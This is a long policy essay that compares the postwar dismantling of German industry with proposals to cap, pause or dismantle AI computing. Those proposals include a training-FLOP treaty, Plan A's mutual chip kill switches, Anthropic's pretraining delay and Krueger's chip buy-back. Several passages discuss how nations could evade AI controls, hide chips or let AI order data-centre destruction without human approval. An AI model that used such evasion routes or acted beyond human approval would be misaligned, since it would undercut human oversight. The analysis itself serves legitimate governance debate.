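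Vonyó offers a third explanation in a separate paper. Bombing had destroyed so many homes in the cities that workers had to live in the countryside, far from the factories. He finds that West German industry had more capital per worker in 1950 than in 1939 but was using little of it, so its main shortage was not machinery.

None of these historians considers dismantling the main cause of the slump. Vladimir Petrov, whom Fandom cites, still argues that Allied policy delayed Europe's recovery. He could be right even though the Allies removed few factories, because their policy also restricted exports and banned iron ore imports until 1948. Hoover was therefore probably right that Germany could not have paid its way in the long run under the 1946 ceilings, but raising the ceilings could not end the shortages of 1947.

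The threat of removal did damage too. Owners had no reason to buy machines for a factory that the Allies might soon dismantle, or even to repair the ones it had. Abelshauser estimates that this "fear factor" reduced industrial capital by almost 3% between April 1945 and June 1948, nearly as much as dismantling did. The Allies eventually spared most of the 1,800 plants on the first list, so much of the neglect was needless. A shorter list that they intended to keep to would have done less harm.

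### Joint control of coal and steel

The western Allies continued to limit German industry after they stopped removing factories. The Petersberg Agreement capped West German steel at 11.1 million tonnes a year and placed the plants spared from dismantling under supervision. A Military Security Board, run by the three western powers, inspected industry and decided which dismantled plants their owners could rebuild. According to instructions published by the Office of the Historian, the American, British and French negotiators were to ensure that the synthetic oil and rubber plants did not make banned products or exceed any limit on output.

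The agreement also committed West Germany to apply to join the International Authority for the Ruhr. The western powers had set up the Authority in 1949 with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and it decided how much of the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export. Its members could protect their own supplies and keep some influence over an industry they feared. This partly realised Stimson's 1944 alternative, though Germany kept the territory.

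Controls that applied only to Germany were hard to maintain once it had become an ally. In 1951 the western powers replaced the list of banned and limited industries with a looser agreement, which mostly controlled capacity. That year West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. From 1952 its High Authority could demand information from coal and steel companies in all six countries, check their answers and fine those that broke the rules. It replaced the Ruhr Authority, and German firms now accepted the same supervision as French ones.

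*Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-52* explains why both sides needed such an arrangement. Germany's neighbours wanted assurance that it would not turn its recovered strength against them, and Germany wanted assurance that they would not bring back the restrictions or close their markets to its goods. Dismantling could provide only the first assurance, and it meant losing the steel and machinery that the neighbours wanted to buy.

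Joint control protected Germany's neighbours less completely than removing the steelworks would have, because a working steelworks can supply an arms factory if the inspectors leave. But steelworks are too large to hide, and inspectors can check how much coal and ore they consume. The Allies also still had troops in Germany, so it is hard to tell how much of the security came from inspection.

### Why dismantling went further in the Soviet zone

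The Soviet Union removed far more from its zone. East German industrial capital grew by more than 40% between 1936 and 1944, but by 1948 it had fallen to about four-fifths of its 1936 level. By one estimate, the plant removed there by 1953 was worth ten times West Germany's loss, although West Germany's economy was several times larger.

The Soviet Union wanted the machinery to rebuild its own industry, and its zone normally grew more food than it needed. The areas that became the British and American zones had accounted for all of Germany's pre-war food deficit. If removing factories there left too few exports to pay for food imports, the occupiers had to feed people, so they bore much of the loss. In the east, the loss fell mostly on Germans, who could not stop the removals.

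The rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West also mattered. *The Audit of Defeat* suggests that it may have been the main reason American policy changed, since the United States wanted a strong western Europe, including West Germany. But Clay stopped deliveries ten months before Truman announced his policy of containing Soviet power, partly because the German economy was in such a bad state. From 1947, the rivalry and the food bill both gave the United States reason to end dismantling, so the case cannot show whether the food bill alone would have been enough.

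The German case shows that a government can have the legal power and the physical means to remove an industry and still stop because it needs what the industry produces. A government that ordered the dismantling of AI chip factories could face the same problem if its army and tax offices ran on AI. Governments that depended less on those factories might be more willing to carry out the order, as the Soviet Union was more willing to dismantle industry in its zone of Germany.

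## Proposals to halt or slow AI progress while existing systems keep running

Several proposals would restrict only the development of stronger AI models and leave existing ones alone, to try to avoid the trouble the occupiers of Germany had in taking away industries that other people needed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* says developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do now. That is largely true of the first day, but over several years a limit on AI capabilities could affect users through prices, inspections and ageing models. One prominent plan would also make the economy depend on chips that a rival government could destroy.

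### A treaty against large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop companies from building it, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join.

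The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The proposed upper limit for training a model is 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times that many. People could keep using both, but no developer could train another model on that scale.

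To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, with the help of sales records, electricity consumption data and intelligence agencies. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a monitored data centre. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later do some of this checking.

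A clinic that drafts its letters with Claude over the internet would notice no change, and it could keep its own server if it used one to run a small model. A company that owns several hundred chips, however, would have to move them and let inspectors see what they were being used for.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect violations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. A developer could probably still update the clinic's model with new medical knowledge, as long as the update stayed below the limit and used approved methods.

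Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI. It argues that governments can count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete for its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. NIPP was criticising American and Chinese policy statements from 2025, but the objection also applies to the treaty. It is weaker against the treaty's method of verification, which would count chips and operations rather than AI systems. It is stronger on the politics, because both countries are competing for more chips, and NIPP thinks China would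 gain from slowing everyone else while it caught up.

### Why it is easier to restrain training than inference

The treaty would spare present users partly because a ban on existing models would be harder to enforce. Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, explains in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can then run it. A government that bans large training runs can concentrate on large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. If it bans a finished model, it has to watch every small group of chips that could run a copy.

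An agreement to halt AI progress cannot rely on developers to delete dangerous models. Suppose China and the United States agree that an American company must destroy one. The company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to China. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. Even tamper-proof training records would not prove that no copy remains, because someone might have reconstructed the weights from signals that leak out of the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

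MIRI's researchers want the ceiling in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. They would allow existing models on the assumption that none is dangerous yet. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if, among other things, it could greatly speed up the development of a dangerous successor. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, so that assumption is weaker than it was when the proposed treaty appeared in November 2025.

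If governments decided that existing models had already exceeded the capability limit, they would have to monitor how people used them. They might allow only approved models, or look for forbidden work such as designing biological weapons. They would also have to track much smaller groups of chips, possibly including a server in a clinic's basement. Imposing the limit late would disrupt users more than imposing it early.

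Barnett grades the ways governments could lose their power to restrain AI as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Releasing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, while society's dependence on AI and losing track of existing chips are difficult to reverse. Barnett argues, much as Collingridge did, that the costs of restraint grow as the technology spreads. People may also come to value AI tools and companions and oppose any limit. Barnett's grade for dependence is a judgement, but it fits the removals of nuclear power and Huawei equipment, which were possible but slow and expensive.

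One of Barnett's remedies is for governments to discourage chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But customers who rent can lose access in an evening, as users of Fable 5 did, so a policy that preserves the option to restrain AI could also give users less control over their own fallback.

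### How cheaper training wears away a limit

A fixed limit on operations gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation:

Operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

Here *r* is the factor by which training gets cheaper each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to the treaty's own limits. The second row assumes that a training run lasts as long as before.

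| Change in what the same model needs | Time if *r* = 3 | Time if *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10²⁴ operations to 10²² | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| From 10,000 chips to 16 | 5.9 years | 1.6 years |

At the slower rate, after a little over four years a developer could train, without permission, a model that now sits at the edge of the ban. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

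This is why the treaty restricts research, although Scher and colleagues say that doing so is normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor. The ceiling can spare ordinary users in the long run only if the research ban holds, but the ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a few researchers with a new idea don't use nearly as much electricity as a hidden data centre.

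### Plan A and its rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI to keep improving, but more slowly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. It estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like the scenario will happen, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

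Plan A tries to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which speeds up the research further. The United States and China would agree to forbid this. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, which would let outsiders check for unsafe methods and help companies in other countries catch up. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause development at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and they could extend the pause until someone knew how to make stronger AI safe.

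Both governments would control the supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers and could send auditors to check. All the chips would go to data centres that both governments could inspect. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is already in large data centres whose owners could declare them, and that the checking equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

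Under Plan A, users would keep what they have and get much more. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The rest live well on a citizens' dividend, which the government funds from the growth. Plan A is therefore consistent with the claim that a slowdown spares users, but it ends in almost complete dependence on AI.

### What would happen if the deal failed

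In Plan A much of the improvement comes from building more chips, while the two governments hold back advances in software. This creates what researchers call a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that somebody could suddenly put to forbidden use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out the effect from the AI Futures Project's own figures. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

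- By 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
- By 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had advanced suddenly after a pause because their inputs had kept improving, and found no clear example. This is some reason to doubt that an overhang must end in a sudden jump, but only a weak one, because few technologies have had an input that grew as quickly as computing power does in Plan A.

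The AI Futures Project proposes to address the overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either country cheated, the other could stop the cheating country's chips and destroy its data centres without killing anyone.

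Forethought argues that this would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. The plan therefore also makes the factories and robots vulnerable to the rival, though by then they would make up most of the physical economy. A government that carried out the threat would lose its own data centres in return.

In 2037, the 92% of Americans without jobs would depend on AI and robots for most of what they bought, and the dividend they paid with would depend on the growth AI and robots produced. Destroying the new capacity would therefore take away both the goods and the income. Many people would not have worked for years, and younger ones might never have learned a trade, so they would be much less prepared than the insurer that kept six employees and an old procedure.

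Kokotajlo says the aim is to return to roughly the position before the deal. That would address the problem of the race, since both sides would restart it with about as much computing power as they had in 2030, but it would do much less for the economy. Forethought notes that countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond their rival's reach, in amounts matching what they had before the deal. If only those chips survived, the world would keep about 1% of its computing power after a breakdown in 2033 and about 0.01% after one in 2040. The stored chips could keep hospitals and power grids running if engineers had prepared for it, but they could not replace an economy that had doubled several times since the deal or restore skills people had lost.

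The main argument for the threat is that nobody should ever have to carry it out, but this works only if both governments believe the threat, which gets harder as their citizens depend more on the chips. Forethought points out that if the United States cheated, China would have to choose between losing its own data centres and joining the race, and the destruction would leave China further behind. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. The western Allies stopped dismantling German factories because of a much smaller loss, the cost of feeding their occupation zones.

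Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies. Stopping the "continue" messages first would be safer because a stopped chip can start again, but this would work only if the cheating party had not secretly disabled the mechanism.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticises the plan, arguing that it describes the inspections and the threat of destruction in detail but not how the parties would make decisions. This matters for users because, in a crisis, somebody would have to decide within days, perhaps hours, whether a suspicious pattern in one data centre justified the loss of nearly all the others.

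Forethought would rather governments did the reverse of Plan A, banning new data centres and chip factories but letting software improve slowly. Less unused hardware would build up, and the economy would have less to lose if the agreement failed. But new software is easier to steal or develop in secret than new hardware, and Forethought thinks models that improve through computing power are probably easier to make safe. Its best argument is that governments that start by limiting hardware can build more later, while those that start with Plan A would have to destroy valuable data centres to change course.

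### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also slow down without a treaty. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

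The delay does not affect models that customers already use. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic risks losing to its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI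 will arrive.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and proposed a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits would slow progress more than the training delay because they would recur with each new model. The estimates below assume that developers keep to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

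| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

\* For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). According to the paper, the effect is small because researchers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

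Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that the company is the only source for both the original and new dates. Anthropic kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them at the time. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

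OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, it later released Astra even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's rules let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

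A common objection to a slowdown in the United States alone is that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more optimistic estimate, that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Even so, a lead of about a year would cover little of the decade of caution in Plan A.

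### How far a ceiling would spare present users

A ceiling leaves existing models running, so users do not need a substitute first, whereas refrigerator owners needed one when governments banned CFCs. The main exception would arise if inspectors stopped trusting each other. Barnett warns that if countries did not trust the devices that distinguish training from inference, they might have to disconnect their chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off. Everyone who relied on those chips would then lose capabilities they already had.

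A halt could cause financial problems sooner. Barnett notes that investors are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A developer that could no longer promise better models might raise its prices or drop services that lose money, and a financially weak one might fail, forcing its customers to switch providers.

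Prices could also fall, because chips now used to train models could serve customers instead, and rivals would be selling products that no longer improved much. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could support years of growth even if development stopped today, though this would require more data centres. If that is right, many of the investments would still pay off, though perhaps more slowly than their owners had hoped. Firms that had borrowed money expecting much stronger models would be most at risk.

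Plan A might also affect some people who never use advanced AI. It allows for the possibility that home computers and games consoles become numerous enough to train AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer chips were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to ration the chips through tradable permits or require a design that cannot train AI.

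A ceiling would leave existing dependence in place and could increase it. A firm that expects a much better model next year has some reason to wait before reorganising its work. If it knows this year's model will stay the best available, it can safely commit to that model and stop paying for an alternative. After ten years under a ceiling, governments might find it easier to keep AI from advancing but harder to withdraw any existing systems.

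### The benefits given up

Some critics think a ceiling would sacrifice too much even if it disrupted no present user. Amodei, whose company was delaying its own model, still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI promises great benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a guest post by Fist and Khan on the economics blog Noahpinion, lists cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour among the possible losses. A patient who dies ten years before AI would have found a treatment has lost something important, even if her hospital kept all its existing software.

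Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now in case it needs to slow AI progress, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Kokotajlo answers the objection about lost benefits by arguing that AI frozen at its present ability would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. If he is right, the loss would be whatever stronger models could add, which nobody can measure in advance.

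The dispute depends largely on how dangerous stronger models would be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and on that view avoiding the risk justifies delaying a cure. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely with the right choices and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain this confidence, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. An enforceable treaty would address the objection that China would get ahead, but not the separate objection that people would have to wait longer for better medicine.

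## Proposals to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them

In April 2026 the computer scientist David Krueger proposed that governments eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. This goes much further than a ceiling, and no one prominent in the AI debate has proposed anything closer to full capability removal. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would keep current AI applications running, but Krueger's plan would leave today's large models with almost no hardware to run on.

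### What Krueger proposes

Krueger is a professor at the University of Montreal who helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment. He helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute but soon left, partly because he thought its safety tests gave false assurance. He now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years unless governments change course, and thinks human extinction could then be more likely than not.

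Under his plan, the United States and China would agree to eliminate giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the techniques for making more. Other countries would join, and each could check that the rest were complying. Governments would buy out the companies involved. They would also pay anyone who handed in chips missing from the official count, perhaps well above the market price. A high price would encourage people to give up hidden chips, but hearing about it too early would encourage them to hoard. Governments might also have to monitor former chip engineers in case they resumed their work in secret.

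In interviews that Mattila published as *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger contrasts this with two courses that he considers worse. One is to "let it rip", allowing people to hand over as many decisions to AI as they like. The other is to "lock it down", allowing powerful AI but policing its use. He thinks that policing it would require a government to watch what everyone does on every computer, because AI is software that people can run on their own computers. If the chips were gone, the government could concentrate on a few factories and data centres.

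### Why the supply chain is a conceivable target

AI chip production depends on very few companies. Nvidia is the leading designer, ahead of AMD and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). These companies pay others to make their chips, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates almost all advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need.

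TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project light onto a silicon wafer. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*. Delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Most of the finished chips go into data centres, which are hard to hide.

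Governments could stop production at several of these points. The Netherlands already requires permits to export EUV machines. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, says the machines also have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded. Using the switches would end new production but leave existing chips running.

To start again, a company would need hard-to-copy expertise and tens of billions of dollars for a factory. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably take more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody today could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips. Barnett also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, but warns that a new manufacturing method might one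 day make the huge factories unnecessary.

Closing only the most advanced factories might not be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei had announced clusters more powerful than any Nvidia system, built with less advanced chips. Huawei compensated by connecting the chips well, though the clusters used more electricity. Krueger accepts that governments might have to remove older technology too, and that this gets harder the further back they go.

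### What else uses the chips and factories

Krueger believes consumers would give up little except AI. They would keep their phones and laptops, which he says have not improved much in recent years anyway. He is right about the devices people already own. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, costs about $30,000 and is designed for data centres, so few households would have anything to hand in.

New phones are a harder case because their processors are made in the same factories as AI chips. Apple's iPhone processors come from TSMC's most advanced production lines. If governments dismantled those lines, phone makers would have to return to older methods. Phones sold in 2018 had chips made without EUV machines and worked well, so most people could probably accept the change, provided that the older factories could make enough chips. But Huawei's clusters suggest that less advanced factories can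 support large-scale AI too. Governments could instead keep the advanced lines open for phones and forbid them to make AI chips, but inspectors would have to stay permanently, because TSMC could quickly return to making AI chips if they left.

Scientists would lose more than phone users would. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on processors from the same family as AMD's AI chips. Exempting such machines would require a technical way to distinguish scientific computing from AI training. One idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast connections. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no quantitative study of which limit would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. The professors writing in Mint propose "scientific preserves", internationally governed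 sites where researchers could use powerful chips for declared projects.

Weather forecasters would be in a better position. Since 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model uses the same kind of chips as a chatbot, but the physics-based model runs on ordinary processors and could serve as a fallback. The centre would still need a factory to replace those processors when they wore out.

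Removing chips would also affect AI that few people want to ban, such as the systems that study proteins or drive cars. Researchers train these systems on chips similar to those used for chatbots, and Krueger's plan would take the chips from everyone. By contrast, slowing OpenAI and Anthropic need not slow these systems, because they have little to do with chatbots, as Newport points out in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*.

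### What would happen to services that rely on AI

Krueger says very little about the people who use AI at work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports that Google alone processed 480 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month in late 2025. That is about 60,000 a month for every person on Earth. Much of this use may have been trivial, so the figure is a poor measure of dependence, but someone would have to separate the trivial uses from the important ones before the chips were dismantled.

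If AI chips were removed worldwide, nobody could switch to another large model the way the Pentagon and most users of Fable 5 did. Small models would still run on ordinary computers, and a clinic might use one to draft its letters. But the insurer with six employees left would have to find 14 more to settle its claims by hand.

The compensation Krueger proposes would not help the insurer, which only rents its AI, because the money would go to the owners of chips and factories. A workable plan would have to pay for replacement staff as well as for chips. It would also need to list the services that could not safely stop and name a replacement for each. Some data centres would have to keep running until those replacements worked. Governments allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for similar reasons.

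Ending chip production before removing any chips would give employers time to adapt. Companies usually expect to replace their servers after five or six years, so computing power would shrink gradually. The remaining computing power would become more expensive, and an advertising firm might outbid a hospital for it, so governments would probably have to ration it.

The nearest thing to a replacement plan is the "hardwired pause" that three Berkeley professors proposed in their Mint article. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Some of the new chips would have a model's weights built into the circuit. Once there were enough new chips, governments would phase out the older ones. The professors warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. Users would keep their AI only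 because the factories stayed open to make the new chips, and Krueger's plan would not let them stay open.

### The reason for acting early

Krueger thinks his plan becomes less effective every year, because more chips are in circulation, more companies learn to make them, and the models that anyone can download get better. He expects an open version of any powerful AI system to appear within roughly a year of the original. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips they failed to find could run something dangerous, and the more tempted they will be to search everybody's computers. In a comment on an online forum, he adds that once a rogue AI is loose, nobody can stop it without tracking down or containing all the copies.

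He also fears that governments caught off guard by an AI disaster would bomb data centres. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including such attacks.

Others argue for halting AI soon without wanting to dismantle anything. *AI Breakout Time* argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so the more capable AI is when a halt begins, the less time anyone who cheats needs to reach dangerous abilities. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also thinks waiting would make a halt harder.

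Scattered chips may also become more useful for training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, and the method would have to improve a great deal before hidden chips could produce a frontier model. Still, governments have reason not to assume that chips are harmless once they leave a data centre.

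### Objections and replies

The expense would be very large. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres will approach $1 trillion, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. They want democracies to build faster, not to stop. A rough sum gives an idea of what a buy-back would cost. In late 2025 Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s:

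3 million chips × $30,000 = $90 billion

The sum may be too high, because Google designs many of its own chips and may pay less for them, and because used chips lose value. But it covers only one company's chips and no factories, and it is about 18 times the approved cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, a job that Congress took years to fund. A government that shared Krueger's estimate of the danger would think the money well spent, but few others would.

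National rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle. According to Cass, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*, the United States has 74% of the world's AI computing power and China has 14%. The United States would therefore give up about five times as much as China. On 13 September 2026 President Trump told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins." Taiwan would have to dismantle the chip factories that Benard and Feith (2026), in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, call the centre of the world's most important technology stack. Other countries would then have one less reason to defend the island.

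Krueger agrees that the United States is the main sticking point, and thinks an American agreement with China might be enough to bring in everyone else. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly replies that most people who want a complete halt are asking for a mutual one. But Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. In one respect, dismantling is easier to verify than a limit on training, because an inspector can see that a data centre is empty without working out what its chips are computing. Hidden chips would remain a problem with either approach.

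Some critics worry more about the people who would enforce a ban than about those who would evade it. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Mattila objects that such controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise, and says that those who want them must first show how AI could destroy humanity. Krueger answers that removing the chips avoids mass surveillance. This is persuasive for the factories, which are few and enormous, but less so for chips already sold, because finding the last of them could require the kind of searches he wants to avoid.

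People would also lose the benefits of advanced AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI capable of designing a deadly virus might also help to design a universal vaccine, and that hampering AI could block tools against other threats to humanity. Some campaigners against superintelligence would not go as far as Krueger. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants a worldwide ban on it but calls AI in general "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". Krueger accepts that the present course could turn out well, even great, but considers it a reckless gamble. He would use the time without advanced AI to work out how to build and govern it safely. As with the proposed treaty, the choice depends mostly on how likely extinction is.

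### Whether destruction would outlast a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that a lasting ban on advanced AI research needs enough support to pass and a continued willingness to enforce it. They argue that a ban that only stopped companies from deploying AI would be a temporary victory at best, because investors could keep funding research while they looked for loopholes or tried to turn public opinion against the ban. When the ban ended, much stronger models would arrive all at once.

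For lasting support, they look to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They think rapid automation could unite labour movements across borders, whereas slow automation would let governments calm people with small concessions. They consider encouraging faster automation to provoke a backlash, a strategy they admit is ethically dubious. Faster automation would also deepen the dependence on AI that a later ban would have to undo.

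Sterri and Skjelbred write about banning research, but their argument helps show what destroying the chips would add to a ban. A rule can disappear overnight, as the controls on Fable 5 did. If the factories were gone, investors could not just wait for a friendlier government, because they would have to spend years rebuilding before earning anything. Other countries would see the construction and have time to object.

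The delay might be shorter than the decade a newcomer would need, since engineers who had built the industry once would remember a good deal and could keep the designs. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips a new project required. Governments would also have to support the dismantling long enough to finish it, which the Allies in Germany did not.

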